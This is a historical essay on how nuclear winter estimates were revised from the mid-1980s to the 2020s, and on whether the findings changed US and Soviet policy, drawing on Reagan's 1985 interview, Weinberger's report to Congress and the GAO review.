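In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued that the apocalyptic version of the theory had become very improbable. They still expected a large nuclear war to disturb the climate seriously, but not to freeze the continents for months. Others soon called this "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider worked at NCAR and had helped to publish one of the first American three-dimensional simulations in 1984. Their article appeared in Foreign Affairs, which had carried Sagan's case for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals two and a half years earlier.

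Three-dimensional models added the seasons, winds and seas that TTAPS had left out. A much simpler calculation in MacCracken's *The Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1988) shows why these matter so much.

He divided the atmosphere into two layers. With ordinary clouds and gases, the ground in this model averages 289 K, or 16°C. If soot makes the upper layer absorb all the sunlight, the ground receives only the infrared heat that comes down from above, and his equations reduce to

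$$\sigma T^4 = \frac{S}{2 - e},$$

where $T$ is the ground temperature in kelvins, $\sigma$ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, $S$ is the average sunlight reaching the Earth (340 watts per square meter) and $e$ is the fraction of infrared radiation that the upper layer absorbs. At the normal value of 0.3, the ground falls to 244 K, or −29°C. If the soot absorbed all the infrared as well, the ground would fall only to 278 K, or 5°C, although MacCracken thought smoke particles were too small for that. Soot in the lower layer alone gives 275 K, so raising the smoke from the lower layer to the upper one costs another 31 degrees.

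A drop of 45°C is far too large, because the calculation assumes that the planet has unlimited time to cool and no ocean to slow the cooling. MacCracken tested the formula on a volcanic eruption and got a cooling of 2.4°C, about three times what such eruptions seem to have caused. Dividing 45°C by the same factor gives 15°C. The correction is crude, since volcanic haze and soot behave differently, but the result is in the middle of the range from the full models. According to MacCracken, those models showed the land cooling by 10 to 20°C in the weeks after a summer war, with spells near or below freezing. A winter war cooled the land less, because the continents get much of their winter warmth from the sea.

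"Autumn" was therefore a fair word for the average temperatures. A place that normally averages 20°C in July would average 0 to 10°C, which is October or November weather in much of the northern United States.

### Autumn in July

Most crops cannot survive October weather in July, so harvests would be little safer under the smaller cooling. SCOPE's biologists had already reached this conclusion, and the White House science office and the US Department of Agriculture convened a panel of agricultural scientists to check their work. The panel's findings appeared as the Committee on Interagency Radiation Research and Policy Coordination's *Review of SCOPE 28 Report on Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (1988).

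The panel accepted SCOPE's assumptions about the war and its smoke, but ran its own growth models for corn and soybeans, which SCOPE's biologists had not had. It concluded that even a brief cooling of 5 to 15°C could destroy crops across the northern middle latitudes or severely reduce production for at least one season. Even the mildest cooling in MacCracken's range, 10°C, is in the middle of that band. The panel admitted that it had used the crop models outside the conditions in which they had been tested. But it had no stake in nuclear winter and used different tools, so its work was a more independent check than most of those the climate modelers did for each other.

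The panel thought SCOPE had understated the harm to food supplies, mostly for reasons unrelated to smoke. It wrote that losing supplies, markets and irrigation dams might cut farm production to nearly zero even if the climate did not change, and that SCOPE's worst case "may be a gross underestimation". This criticism was a little unfair, because SCOPE's steering committee had made the same argument more briefly.

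The argument also makes it harder to stress the climate, because if American farming would collapse anyway, a cold summer would add little to the famine in the United States. The cold matters most in countries that nobody bombs, where the fields, roads and fuel depots would survive but the crops would fail.

The panel's chairman had described the panel as "in general agreement" with SCOPE's conclusions. William Graham, President Reagan's science adviser, was more reserved. He wrote in his covering letter that the panel had found the methods sound, but that this did not amount to endorsing the conclusions.

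Researchers also disagreed about stored food. SCOPE's biologists thought that most countries would run out within a few weeks or months. In *Nuclear Winter: Implications for civil defense*, analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote that both superpowers always held at least a year's reserve, though they would struggle to distribute it after a war. The analysts expected the Soviet Union to suffer more than the United States because it lies farther north and its farms produce less. Both claims about reserves can be true, and together they suggest that countries that import food would go hungry first.

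### Less smoke, but blacker

After their report came out, the ENUWAR scientists met in Geneva in November 1987 and in Moscow from March 21 to 25, 1988. The Moscow meeting was much larger than the one Moiseyev had hosted there in 1984. Turco, Ackerman, MacCracken and the American climatologist Alan Robock came, as did Golitsyn, Stenchikov, Kondratyev, Svirezhev and Velikhov, along with scientists from Britain, Japan, India, Poland, China and other countries. During the visit, MacCracken, Robock and Stenchikov went to see the wife and daughter of Aleksandrov, who had been missing for three years.

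In 1988 the scientists estimated that if most of the cities in the warring countries burned in summer, temperatures could drop by as much as 15 to 30°C in some regions for days to weeks. Their 1985 estimate was a drop of 20 to 40°C under dense smoke. They could also now check how their models moved particles against measurements of the radioactive material released at Chernobyl in 1986, which instruments had tracked across Europe.

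Researchers now expected less smoke, but they also thought each particle absorbed nearly five times as much light as the early studies had assumed, so the two corrections nearly canceled out. MacCracken, for example, assumed 2,000 explosions of 0.5 MT over cities and suburbs, which would set fire to about 100,000 square kilometers. At 30 kilograms of fuel per square meter, 3,000 Tg would burn. If 2 percent became soot, that would make 60 Tg, and he assumed rain would wash out half of it, leaving 30 Tg.

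The remaining 30 Tg absorbs 10 square meters per gram, so it blocks as much light as an opaque sheet of 300 million square kilometers. The 225 Tg of smoke in TTAPS, at 2 square meters per gram, is equivalent to a sheet of 450 million. The newer estimate therefore has two thirds of the absorption with less than a seventh of the mass.

These were central guesses within a very wide range. Joyce Penner, MacCracken's colleague at Livermore, thought the absorption optical depth could be anywhere from about 0.1 to about 5. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, 82 percent of its direct light gets through at a depth of 0.1, and less than a hundredth of a percent gets through at 5. The climate models gave fairly similar results for a given amount of soot, but Penner, an expert on smoke, could not rule out a war that hardly dimmed the sun.

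Turco, an American, and Golitsyn, a Soviet scientist, wrote a technical summary of the new results together for the magazine Environment. The 1985 volumes had no such pairing among their main authors. Malone cited the article in his 1989 letter to The Scientist as proof that the findings had held. A reply in the same newspaper drew the opposite conclusion from it, because Turco and Golitsyn had calculated separate results for low, medium and high amounts of smoke and had no firm way to choose between them. The reply was right that the amount of smoke was uncertain, but the basic conclusion had not changed, as Malone said.

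### The United Nations study

The UN General Assembly first asked for its own study in December 1985, but a financial crisis delayed the work for a year. Eleven experts then met three times between March 1987 and April 1988 and produced the United Nations' *Study on the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war* (1988). They included Golitsyn from the Soviet Union, Malone from the United States and Ye Duzheng, a meteorologist from Beijing. The others came from Sweden, Hungary, Togo, Venezuela, Egypt, Australia, Japan and a rice research institute in the Philippines.

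The group concluded that a major war would carry a "high risk of a global environmental disruption" and that the remaining uncertainties were unlikely to overturn this. It thought the risk would be greatest if the attacks struck large northern cities in summer. It accepted that three-dimensional models predicted less cooling than TTAPS had, but judged that this smaller cooling could still seriously damage farming for months to years.

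The experts also decided to use the term "nuclear winter" as little as possible, because most of the planet's surface would not freeze. This was a concession to the critics. Schneider, who had argued for a milder outcome, had attended one of the group's workshops in New York, so its members had heard the argument from him directly.

The eleven members adopted the report by consensus. That December the General Assembly commended it to every member state and asked governments to send their views by September 1989, according to a later United Nations document.

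The UN study carried more political weight than a new scientific test would have, but it did not test the findings again. Golitsyn had contributed to SCOPE's first volume and co-written two reviews for the World Climate Research Programme, which upheld the prediction of serious cooling from 100 to 200 Tg of smoke. He then sat on the UN group and co-wrote the 1988 article with Turco. Malone had signed SCOPE's foreword. MacCracken co-wrote one of the reviews and advised the UN group in Geneva, where its members spent two days at the ENUWAR meeting and another day in a joint workshop. Some of the same people worked on several of these assessments, so SCOPE, the two reviews, the UN study and the 1988 article should not be counted as five separate confirmations.

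### TTAPS after seven years

In January 1990, Turco and colleagues reassessed their theory in *Science*. For the most likely amounts of soot, they now expected a midsummer war to cool northern middle-latitude land by 10 to 20°C on average and by up to 35°C in places, with freezing temperatures in some regions.

The five scientists had changed nearly every number that led to this result. The newest inventories contained a third to a half as much construction lumber as the first ones, while the figures for oil and plastics had held steady. The scientists put soot at about 1 percent of the fuel's weight for wood, 5 percent or more for plastics and 3 to 10 percent for petroleum. They now expected urban fuel to produce, on average, five or six times as much soot per ton burned as they had expected in 1983.

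They also thought rain would remove less of the smoke. In 1983 they had assumed that rain clouds formed by the fires would immediately wash out 25 to 50 percent of the smoke, but they now put the figure for soot at no more than 10 to 25 percent. Water droplets form readily on wood smoke but not on fresh soot. In one set of laboratory tests, 25 to 75 percent of wood smoke particles could seed a droplet, but only about 1 percent of soot particles from kerosene could. A fire might also produce so many small droplets that few would grow large enough to fall.

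The new TTAPS estimate that 75 to 90 percent of the soot would stay in the air was reasonable, but it was based on small fires and computer simulations, and other informed people disagreed. MacCracken had used 50 percent only two years earlier. Applied to his 60 Tg of soot, the new TTAPS figures would leave 45 to 54 Tg in the air instead of 30.

Turco and his coauthors wrote that these adjustments had largely offset each other and that the predicted effects had changed relatively little. That is true if the 1983 result is summarized as a drop of 10 to 25°C, as they now did, but the average predicted drop had fallen by around half from the 1983 baseline of about 35°C. They also kept their most disputed claim in a modified form, writing that about 100 MT aimed at cities could ignite up to half of the fuel in the major commercial and industrial centers.

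### Damage or repair?

Critics treated the smaller numbers as a retraction. Five months after Thompson and Schneider's article, Seitz (1986) wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the theory had been "laid to rest" (*The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*). The blog post *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) quotes harsher criticism. George Rathjens of MIT called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory", and the climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in Nature in 1986 that the subject had "become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity".

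The critics had a case, since Sagan had raised the possibility of human extinction and by 1988 MacCracken was writing that current estimates did not include it. Because the publicity had come before the published paper, the corrections looked like a retreat. A government that wanted to ignore the subject could now quote respectable scientists in support.

Critics mostly attacked TTAPS and the publicity around it. SCOPE had been more cautious from the start, and the later drop in its cooling estimate was modest for such a new field. Its biologists' work did not depend on the highest cooling estimate, and agronomists working for a skeptical government could find no fault with the main result.

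Most of the scientists who revised the assessment had helped make it, and they worked on both sides of the Cold War. Stenchikov corrected the Soviet absorption error in 1985. By the end of the decade, Livermore's MacCracken and the TTAPS group, whose early estimates had differed widely, both estimated an average summer cooling of 10 to 20°C.

On balance, the revisions improved the shared assessment but damaged the idea's reputation. The two effects are hard to separate in practice because few people outside the field knew that SCOPE and TTAPS were different projects. The more serious weakness was that the amount of soot remained nearly as uncertain as before, even though this work had narrowed the range of estimated temperatures for a given amount.

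### How much soot reaches the stratosphere?

Research nearly stopped when the Cold War ended and picked up again in 2007, when several of the original scientists studied a hypothetical nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Turco, Toon, Robock and Stenchikov co-wrote an influential paper that year, according to *An Introductory Resource Guide for Researchers, Teachers, and Students* from the Princeton Program on Science and Global Security. The same researchers also used newer models to recalculate the effects of a war between the United States and Russia.

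The main change was that the cold is now expected to last longer. The scientists of the 1980s knew that sun-heated soot could rise into the stratosphere, above the rain. MacCracken expected a cooling of several degrees to last a year or more once smoke got that high. In the newer models, the soot stays up for many years. Estimates of the peak cooling have fallen since 1983, but SCOPE's biologists had considered duration more important for the food supply.

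| Estimate | War | Smoke or soot in the air | Peak cooling | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 baseline | 5,000 MT | About 225 Tg of smoke | About 35°C on land, in year-round average sunlight | Months |
| SCOPE, 1985 | About 6,000 MT | 50 to 150 Tg of smoke, including 30 Tg of carbon | 20 to 40°C on land under dense smoke, summer | Weeks, then possibly several degrees for months to years |
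| MacCracken, 1988 | About 5,000 MT | 30 Tg of soot | 10 to 20°C on land, summer | Weeks, then several degrees for a year or more |
| ENUWAR in Moscow, 1988 | Most cities in the warring countries burn | A range of amounts | 15 to 30°C in some regions, summer | Days to weeks |
| Turco and colleagues, 1990 | Full-scale war | Soot from 25 to 75% of urban fuel | 10 to 20°C on average in northern middle latitudes, up to 35°C locally, midsummer | Lasting effects in the Southern Hemisphere |
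| University modelers since 2007 | United States and Russia | 150 Tg of soot | Several degrees, averaged over the globe | Years |
| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | About 5 Tg of soot | 1 to 2°C, averaged over the globe | Decades |
| Reisner and colleagues, 2018 (Los Alamos) | India and Pakistan | Much less soot in the stratosphere | Negligible | None to speak of |

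These rows can't be plotted as a trend because they report different quantities. Some give smoke and others soot, which absorbs several times as much light per gram. The 150 Tg in the recent American-Russian simulations is five times the carbon that SCOPE assumed, even though the arsenals have shrunk. Some rows give the cooling in the worst region and others an average. Global averages look especially mild because most of the globe is sea, which cools less than land. If the land cooled by 15°C and the sea by 4°C, the global figure would be about 7°C.

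*The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* compares Robock's single-digit temperature drop, which includes the oceans, with the TTAPS paper's −25°C, which is a land temperature rather than a drop, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory reviewers add that some studies skip the war scenario and start from an assumed amount of smoke, which makes it hard to relate their results to any particular war.

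The two India-Pakistan studies at the bottom of the table reached conflicting results. Michael Mills and his coauthors found cooling that lasted for decades. Jon Reisner's group at Los Alamos simulated the fires themselves and found that too little soot would rise high enough to matter. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that real firestorms do loft soot that high. According to the Princeton Program on Science and Global Security, modelers mostly agree about how the climate would respond if soot reached the stratosphere and stayed there, but they disagree about how much fuel a modern city contains, whether it would burn as a firestorm, and how far the plume would rise.

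A 2022 paper by Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps narrowed the last of these questions by showing that heat from a fire alone cannot lift smoke into the stratosphere. The plume also needs the heat that water vapor releases when it condenses into cloud. Whether smoke gets that high therefore depends on the humidity of the air over the city. But the same condensation can also produce rain that washes the soot out.

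In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, published in Arms Control Today, Andrew Ross (2025) blames the disagreement largely on institutions. He argues that university scientists find severe effects while scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories play them down, and that the laboratories have an interest in doing so. He also says that laboratory scientists do not collaborate with the university groups, who learn about the laboratories' work from conferences and published papers.

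The interests are real, but his division is too neat. The Johns Hopkins reviewers counted studies from both Los Alamos and Livermore in the recent revival, and described only the Los Alamos study as finding negligible effects. MacCracken and Penner did much to develop the theory at Livermore in the 1980s. If Ross is right about the lack of collaboration, American weapons scientists now work less closely with American university modelers than MacCracken and Penner did with Soviet modelers.

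In a defense law for fiscal year 2021, Congress had the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, commission an outside review from the National Academies. The review committee published its report in June 2025. It heard from Robock and Toon as well as from Reisner and others at the laboratories, but it ran no models and did not estimate the effects of any particular war. According to Ross, the committee found general agreement that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the globe substantially, but conflicting evidence on whether that much soot would get there. It largely avoided saying which studies were more credible, and called for sustained research with several models.

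That caution is defensible, since no one has measured the fires in question. It also leaves the official American position on the central uncertainty still close to what the Academies wrote in 1985, when they saw a "clear possibility" of severe effects but could not say how likely they were.

An international panel is now studying the effects of nuclear war on climate, health, farming and economies, over periods from days to decades. The United Nations General Assembly commissioned the study in December 2024. It is the first such UN study since 1988, and Ross expects the panel to publish it in 2027.

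## Did the findings change what leaders in Washington believed?

The findings probably changed very little of what leaders in Washington believed. Officials in the Reagan administration knew about the danger early, paid for research on it and conceded that it might be real. But they are not known to have changed a weapon, a target or a civil defense plan because of it. When Reagan raised nuclear winter in a 1985 interview, he used it to argue for a missile defense program that he had announced seven months before most Americans heard of the theory.

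### What would count as influence

Leaders sometimes talk up a danger they don't much believe in, or say nothing about one that worries them. Speeches are therefore weak evidence of threat perception, which is what leaders believe about the source, likelihood and severity of a danger. A good case that nuclear winter changed a leader's mind would need four things:

- private records, such as a diary or the minutes of a meeting, in which the leader treats nuclear winter as a reason for doing something;
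- a change of view or policy that came after the findings;
- altered war plans, weapons or budgets, since these cost more than words;
- no better explanation for the change.

This test is better at detecting influence than at ruling it out. A leader could take nuclear winter seriously and still decide that existing policy was the best protection against it, in which case no plan or budget would change. The Pentagon claimed in 1985 to have reached that conclusion. One way to judge such a claim is to ask whether any finding, however bad, would have led it to change policy.

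### A warning from Livermore

The government's own scientists made similar estimates before Sagan published his. *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange* (Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues, 1983) set out Livermore's preliminary findings on August 15, eleven weeks before Sagan's *Parade* article. A notice on the cover of this internal report barred distributing or citing it outside the laboratory without permission.

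The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that gets government documents declassified, publicized the study, which came from a laboratory that designed nuclear weapons, in October 2024. According to Portside (2024), which reposted the Archive's account, the study estimated that a full-scale war could cut the light reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C. That is close to the 35°C of the TTAPS baseline.

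Livermore shared the substance of this work openly. At a seminar in Erice between August 19 and 23, MacCracken gave preliminary estimates of the cooling (MacCracken 1983, in *Nuclear War*). Aleksandrov presented the Soviet model at the same seminar, so Soviet scientists heard a weapons laboratory's figures within days of the internal report.

The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency prepared its own briefing chart in February 1984, showing the "atmospheric trauma" that smoke from nuclear fires would cause (reproduced by the National Security Archive). It is unclear whether the chart or the Livermore study ever reached Reagan or his secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger. But their advisers on nuclear weapons knew of the problem, so ignorance is a poor explanation for what the administration did next.

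### Reagan in the Oval Office

Reagan made his best-known remark on nuclear winter in an interview with four New York Times reporters in the Oval Office on February 11, 1985, according to the official transcript (Reagan Library, 1985). The newspaper printed its own version, *Transcript of Reagan Interview on a Range of Foreign Issues* (The New York Times, 1985), the next day. The CIA's online archive gives the publication date as February 22, but this must be a cataloging error, because the clipping is dated February 12.

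Reagan brought up the climate unprompted when a reporter asked whether the Strategic Defense Initiative would protect cities or only missile silos. He replied that he wanted to stop all or most of the incoming weapons. Even an attack on silos would kill a great many people, he said, and "a great many reputable scientists" were warning that a nuclear war might leave no victor because it would wipe out the Earth as people knew it. He recalled the volcanic eruptions of the 1800s that had brought snow in July and a year without a summer. If one volcano could do that, he asked, what would a whole nuclear exchange do? He said the nuclear winter that scientists were talking about was "possible."

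Reagan's next sentence began with "So" and returned to missile defense, which he wanted to place wherever it would keep missiles from reaching their targets. In the full exchange, his previous remark was another reason for a program that most of the scientists warning of nuclear winter opposed. Quoted alone, the remark sounds as if he was accepting a warning from those scientists, who wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons.

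Newspapers at the time treated the interview as a story about missile defense. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan to Push ‘Star Wars’ Even After Arms Ban* reported that Reagan had said explicitly for the first time that he would continue the research even if Moscow met his demands on offensive missiles. His main argument did not depend on nuclear winter. He compared missile defense to gas masks, which armies had kept after most countries agreed to ban poison gas in 1925, in case somebody cheated.

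The National Security Archive also quotes Reagan as calling nuclear winter "theoretically possible". Those words do not appear in the interview, so he presumably said them on another occasion. He acknowledged the possibility but did not say how likely he thought it was.

Reagan had held strong views on nuclear war for years. In a radio address in April 1982, before anyone had calculated the cooling from smoke, he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Seven weeks earlier he had received his first full briefing on American war plans. The briefing papers predicted that a Soviet attack would cause up to 80 million American losses, a third of the population, according to the History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified*. That prediction was reason enough to conclude that nobody would win, even without a climate model.

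Reagan's views on missile defense also predated the nuclear winter findings. He announced the program in March 1983, a month before the closed review of TTAPS in Massachusetts. On October 10, nearly three weeks before Sagan's article, he watched an advance tape of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". The diary entry is the kind of private record that the test requires, but it concerns a film about blast, burns and fallout, not nuclear winter.

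On January 16, 1984, less than a month after the TTAPS paper appeared in *Science*, Reagan took a more conciliatory tone in a speech that called for more dialogue with Moscow. Several other explanations for the change are at least as plausible as the paper's influence. The downing of the Korean airliner and the Able Archer exercise had made the previous autumn dangerous, and he was about to run for reelection.

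The declassified record on Reagan and nuclear weapons is large but incomplete. *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Lettow, 2006) points to directives, memos, speech drafts and summit transcripts that bear on his efforts to eliminate the possibility of nuclear war. *Nuclear Winter or the Effects of a Nuclear War* (2021), the Reagan Library's guide to White House files on the subject, warns that archivists may still be withholding some papers, most often for national security reasons. A memo in which Reagan cited nuclear winter as a reason for a decision could still turn up.

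### Weinberger's answer to Congress

In the defense authorization act for 1985, Congress required the secretary of defense to review the science, assess its implications for nuclear strategy, arms control and civil defense, and explain how he would put the results into practice. Weinberger (1985) responded in March with a 17-page report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*.

He accepted the basic mechanism, on which he found "fairly general agreement", but said no one could predict how far temperatures would fall. A Pentagon advisory panel had told him that the evidence could not rule out either months of freezing weather or no lasting effect.

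Much of this was fair, and he relied heavily on the National Academies, which had stressed the same uncertainties. His examples were more selective. To show how far estimates could differ, he cited Small and Bush's study of 3,500 hypothetical rural targets, which found less smoke than TTAPS by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. But these figures covered only wildfires, and he gave no comparable estimate for cities, the main source of the dangerous smoke.

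On policy, Weinberger concluded that deterrence, arms control and missile defense all remained "fundamentally sound", and he presented each as a remedy for nuclear winter:

| Existing policy | How Weinberger said it would help |
|---|---|
| Modernizing the nuclear forces | More accurate weapons need less yield, and better communications make it easier to stop a war from escalating |
| Negotiated cuts in missile warheads, by about a third to 5,000 on each side | They strengthen deterrence and might reduce the damage somewhat if it failed |
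| Strategic Defense Initiative | It would destroy warheads before they could explode over their targets |
| Retiring older missiles such as the Titan | Their replacements might carry less risk of affecting the climate |

He admitted that the administration had adopted these policies before anyone was studying the effect on climate, so the findings could not have prompted them. He also recalled that officials had faced earlier scares about the global effects of nuclear war, and had decided each time that the basic policy was sound even if the effect proved very severe. The policy evidently did not depend on how bad the effects were, so a worse estimate would probably not have changed it.

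Weinberger argued that even a single layer of missile defense might do more to protect the climate than any cuts Moscow was likely to accept soon. The proposed one-third cut to 5,000 missile warheads implies that each side had about 7,500. If the Soviet Union fired all of its warheads and the defense stopped 90 percent, which would have been an extraordinary success, 750 would still get through, more than Sagan's threshold of a few hundred explosions over cities. Such a defense would save a great many lives, but on Sagan's assumptions it would not reliably prevent a nuclear winter. The proposed cuts would not have prevented one either, and Weinberger conceded that cuts achievable in the near term were unlikely to significantly reduce the consequences of an all-out war.

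Sagan testified about the report at a House hearing on March 14. The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study* reports that he said it would earn a D, or perhaps a C minus, as a student paper. He complained that the Pentagon had used it to justify the administration's policies instead of reexamining them, and that it hardly considered the effects on food or society. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, replied that he had not heard a word of science from Sagan. Perle argued that an effective deterrent was the best assurance against nuclear winter, and that the findings therefore made a strong nuclear force more important.

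His reasoning is valid if one believes, as he did, that a strong nuclear force prevents nuclear war. By the same reasoning, scientific findings that nuclear war would be more terrible strengthened the case for the forces he already wanted.

### Targets, shelters and money

Congress was dissatisfied and ordered Weinberger to write a second report by March 1, 1986. Congress's auditing agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), published a review of nuclear winter on March 27 and found no change in policy. GAO staff interviewed many defense officials, who knew about the theory but were not planning to do anything about it.

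The most telling evidence came from an official on the Joint Chiefs' planning staff, who said that nobody had issued or planned new guidance because of nuclear winter. He also said that when planners assessed the effects of using a weapon on a target, they counted only immediate blast damage. An assessment that leaves out fire includes no estimate of what would burn or how much smoke it would produce.

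Weinberger had told Congress that American strategy "consciously does not target population". In 1991 Rueter and Kalil wrote in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* that targeting plans still called for attacks on cities. Both statements can be true, because factories, headquarters and rail yards are often in cities. The GAO pointed out that the official answer left open how many such targets the United States would strike. A burning city would have the same effect on the climate whether the intended target was its people or its rail yard.

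Civil defense did not change either. The Federal Emergency Management Agency told both Weinberger and the GAO that the science was too uncertain to justify new policies. Critics often said the country could not protect its people from even the immediate effects of an attack, which made plans for a year without harvests seem unrealistic. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory reviewers think official interest later faded partly because the available remedies were impractical, though they put more weight on the end of the Cold War.

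Research was the one area where the findings clearly changed what the government did. Combining Weinberger's figures with the GAO's gives the following spending:

| Fiscal year | Defense Department | All agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | $0.4 million | Not given |
| 1984 | $1.1 million | Not given |
| 1985 | $1.5 million | About $3.5 million |
| 1986 | $2.5 million | About $5.5 million |

The Pentagon's spending began in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 1983, a month before Sagan's article appeared. The research on smoke and the National Academies' early interest in it therefore prompted the spending, not the later publicity.

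The government spent little on nuclear winter research. Congress gave the Strategic Defense Initiative about $1.4 billion in fiscal 1985, some 400 times what all the agencies together spent on that research. The chairman of the committee that drafted a government-wide research plan told the GAO that it had considered as much as $50 million in new money over five years. Its options for fiscal 1986 ranged from no new money to $10.5 million. After a long review that included the White House budget office and the Pentagon, the administration approved $2 million, which the agencies had to take from their other programs. The White House science office denied that the committee had considered the options and asked the GAO to leave them out of its report. It also complained that the GAO was giving the theory more validity than it deserved by discussing policy at all.

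The low budget affected the policy debate as well as the science. Fire and smoke were among the biggest uncertainties, but observing a single large fire from the air cost between $400,000 and $1 million, so the extra $2 million would have paid for at most five observations. The administration said that policy had to wait until scientists reduced these uncertainties, and one official expected to wait four or five years, yet the administration's low funding slowed the research. More money might not have settled the question, since some scientists doubted that forest fires could show how a city would burn. Still, an administration that feared nuclear winter would probably have tried harder to find out.

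### Hawks, doves and the same smoke

Outside the government, too, people mostly interpreted nuclear winter to fit what they already believed. Rueter and Kalil reviewed the strategic debate and found that "hawks" and "doves" had responded ideologically. Hawks used the findings to support modernization, limited nuclear options, missile defense and weapons that would do less environmental damage. Doves used them to support arms control, disarmament or a simple threat of mutual destruction. Only a third group, the "pragmatic Center", seemed more flexible to them.

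The hawks' argument for new weapons starts from the fact that fires cause nuclear winter. A more accurate missile can destroy the same silo with a smaller explosion. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, so if a missile lands twice as close, it needs only

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

of the yield. The area that the heat can set on fire is roughly proportional to yield, so it also falls to about an eighth. A warhead that burrows into the ground before exploding would start even fewer fires. On this argument the way to avoid nuclear winter is to build new weapons, and a freeze on nuclear weapons would be harmful because it would keep the older, dirtier ones in service. Weinberger made this case against a freeze in his report.

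The physics is sound for an isolated silo, but it helps much less in a city. In TTAPS, a thousand warheads of only 0.1 MT each caused a nuclear winter when used against cities. Explosions near the ground also produce more fallout, as Weinberger acknowledged, and the GAO recorded the view that developing such weapons could fuel the arms race.

A 1984 article in The Harvard Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, argued the other side. Each superpower kept a huge arsenal so that enough of it would survive a surprise attack to strike back. But the article cited TTAPS to argue that even a first strike confined to military targets would ruin the grain-growing regions of the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, and the attacker would starve even if the victim never fired back. It concluded that neither side would then need to retaliate, and that they could stop competing over whose forces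 would survive.

This argument works only if Soviet leaders believed in nuclear winter and expected it from every attack they might consider. Weinberger replied that nobody could be confident of either. The GAO pointed out that belief in nuclear winter could also weaken deterrence. If both sides believed in a definite threshold, an aggressor might attack just below it and gamble that the victim would not retaliate for fear of crossing it. Soviet leaders might also not expect nuclear winter from a January attack on silos surrounded by farmland, which might make little smoke.

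Rueter and Kalil's finding is convincing as a description of the debate, but it does not quite prove that nobody changed their mind. Two people can both become more afraid of nuclear war and still disagree about how to prevent it. Still, so few people in the debate seem to have moved to a policy they had previously opposed that the ideological reading is more likely. Rueter and Kalil also noticed that several major books on nuclear strategy from around 1990, including Weinberger's Pentagon memoir *Fighting for Peace*, did not discuss nuclear winter.

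### Rubinson's case for influence

The historian Paul Rubinson argues in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (2014) that the nuclear winter episode influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons despite disputes about the science. He disagrees with those who dismiss the whole episode, and thinks it gave scientists a way to challenge what their governments said about nuclear war.

Knoblauch (2014), reviewing Rubinson's article, thinks that it if anything understates Sagan's public campaign. Sagan worked with a public relations firm, prepared presentations for a tour of college campuses and joined the televised discussion after *The Day After*, where tens of millions of people heard his warning. But Knoblauch also writes that Congress largely ignored nuclear winter. He cites the historian Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest account of nuclear winter and concluded that it did little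 to shape policy. Badash also argued that the administration co-opted the idea to promote deterrence and missile defense, which agrees with the transcript of Reagan's interview.

Congress did more than the phrase "largely ignored" suggests. Senators Kennedy and Hatfield brought Soviet scientists to the Senate in December 1983. Representative Timothy Wirth and several colleagues promoted an amendment to the defense bill in May 1984, and the final act required Weinberger's report. Committees held several hearings, and Congress then demanded the second report. None of this would have happened without the scientific findings, so Rubinson's claim about the debate easily passes the tests of timing and rival explanations. But his evidence for the United States concerns what people argued about, while Badash was writing about what the government did, so both can be right. Because of nuclear winter,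 the Pentagon had to defend its policies in public on a new subject, but it did not change them.

In a nonbinding provision of the Foreign Relations Authorization Act for fiscal 1986 and 1987, Congress also urged the president to use arms talks to propose a joint study of nuclear winter to the Soviet Union. The two governments would share information, much as the scientists had been doing, and consider what nuclear winter meant for the security of both. Britain, France and China would join later. Weinberger had written that all the nuclear powers ought to have a common understanding of the danger. But at the House hearing, Perle had rejected Sagan's suggestion of a joint Soviet-American team, saying that Soviet scientists let politics taint their findings. Skryabin, White and Malone were supervising such a study for SCOPE at the time, and its results came out six months later.

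## Did the findings change what Soviet leaders believed?

The findings may have influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from March 1985. He later said that knowing about nuclear winter had pushed him toward disarmament, but in the published records of what he told colleagues at the time, he gave other reasons. Nobody has shown that his predecessors changed any policy because of the findings. Soviet officials certainly used the findings as propaganda.

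Accounts differ over how much the nuclear winter findings influenced Soviet leaders. Leon Goure, the Pentagon's analyst of the Soviet work, thought Moscow valued the theory as a way to influence Western opinion. Gorbachev said the theory was one reason for his own decisions, and Alan Robock and his colleagues make a similar claim in the title of their history of the subject. In a Boston Review essay, the historian Vladislav Zubok attributes the turn toward disarmament mainly to Gorbachev's plans for reforming the Soviet Union, but also to the Chernobyl accident, the dispute over missile defense and the Western peace movements.

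### A theme for foreign audiences

Goure built his case on what Soviet officials and scientists published. Some of his best evidence comes from the Moscow scientists' conference of May 1983. Boris Ponomarev, a secretary of the Communist Party's Central Committee, told the participants that the party wanted them to show how grave the consequences of a nuclear war would be and how false it was to talk of a "limited" one. It also wanted them to expose American proposals on medium-range missiles as deceptions, resist the idea that both superpowers were equally to blame, and break down barriers to cooperation with foreigners.

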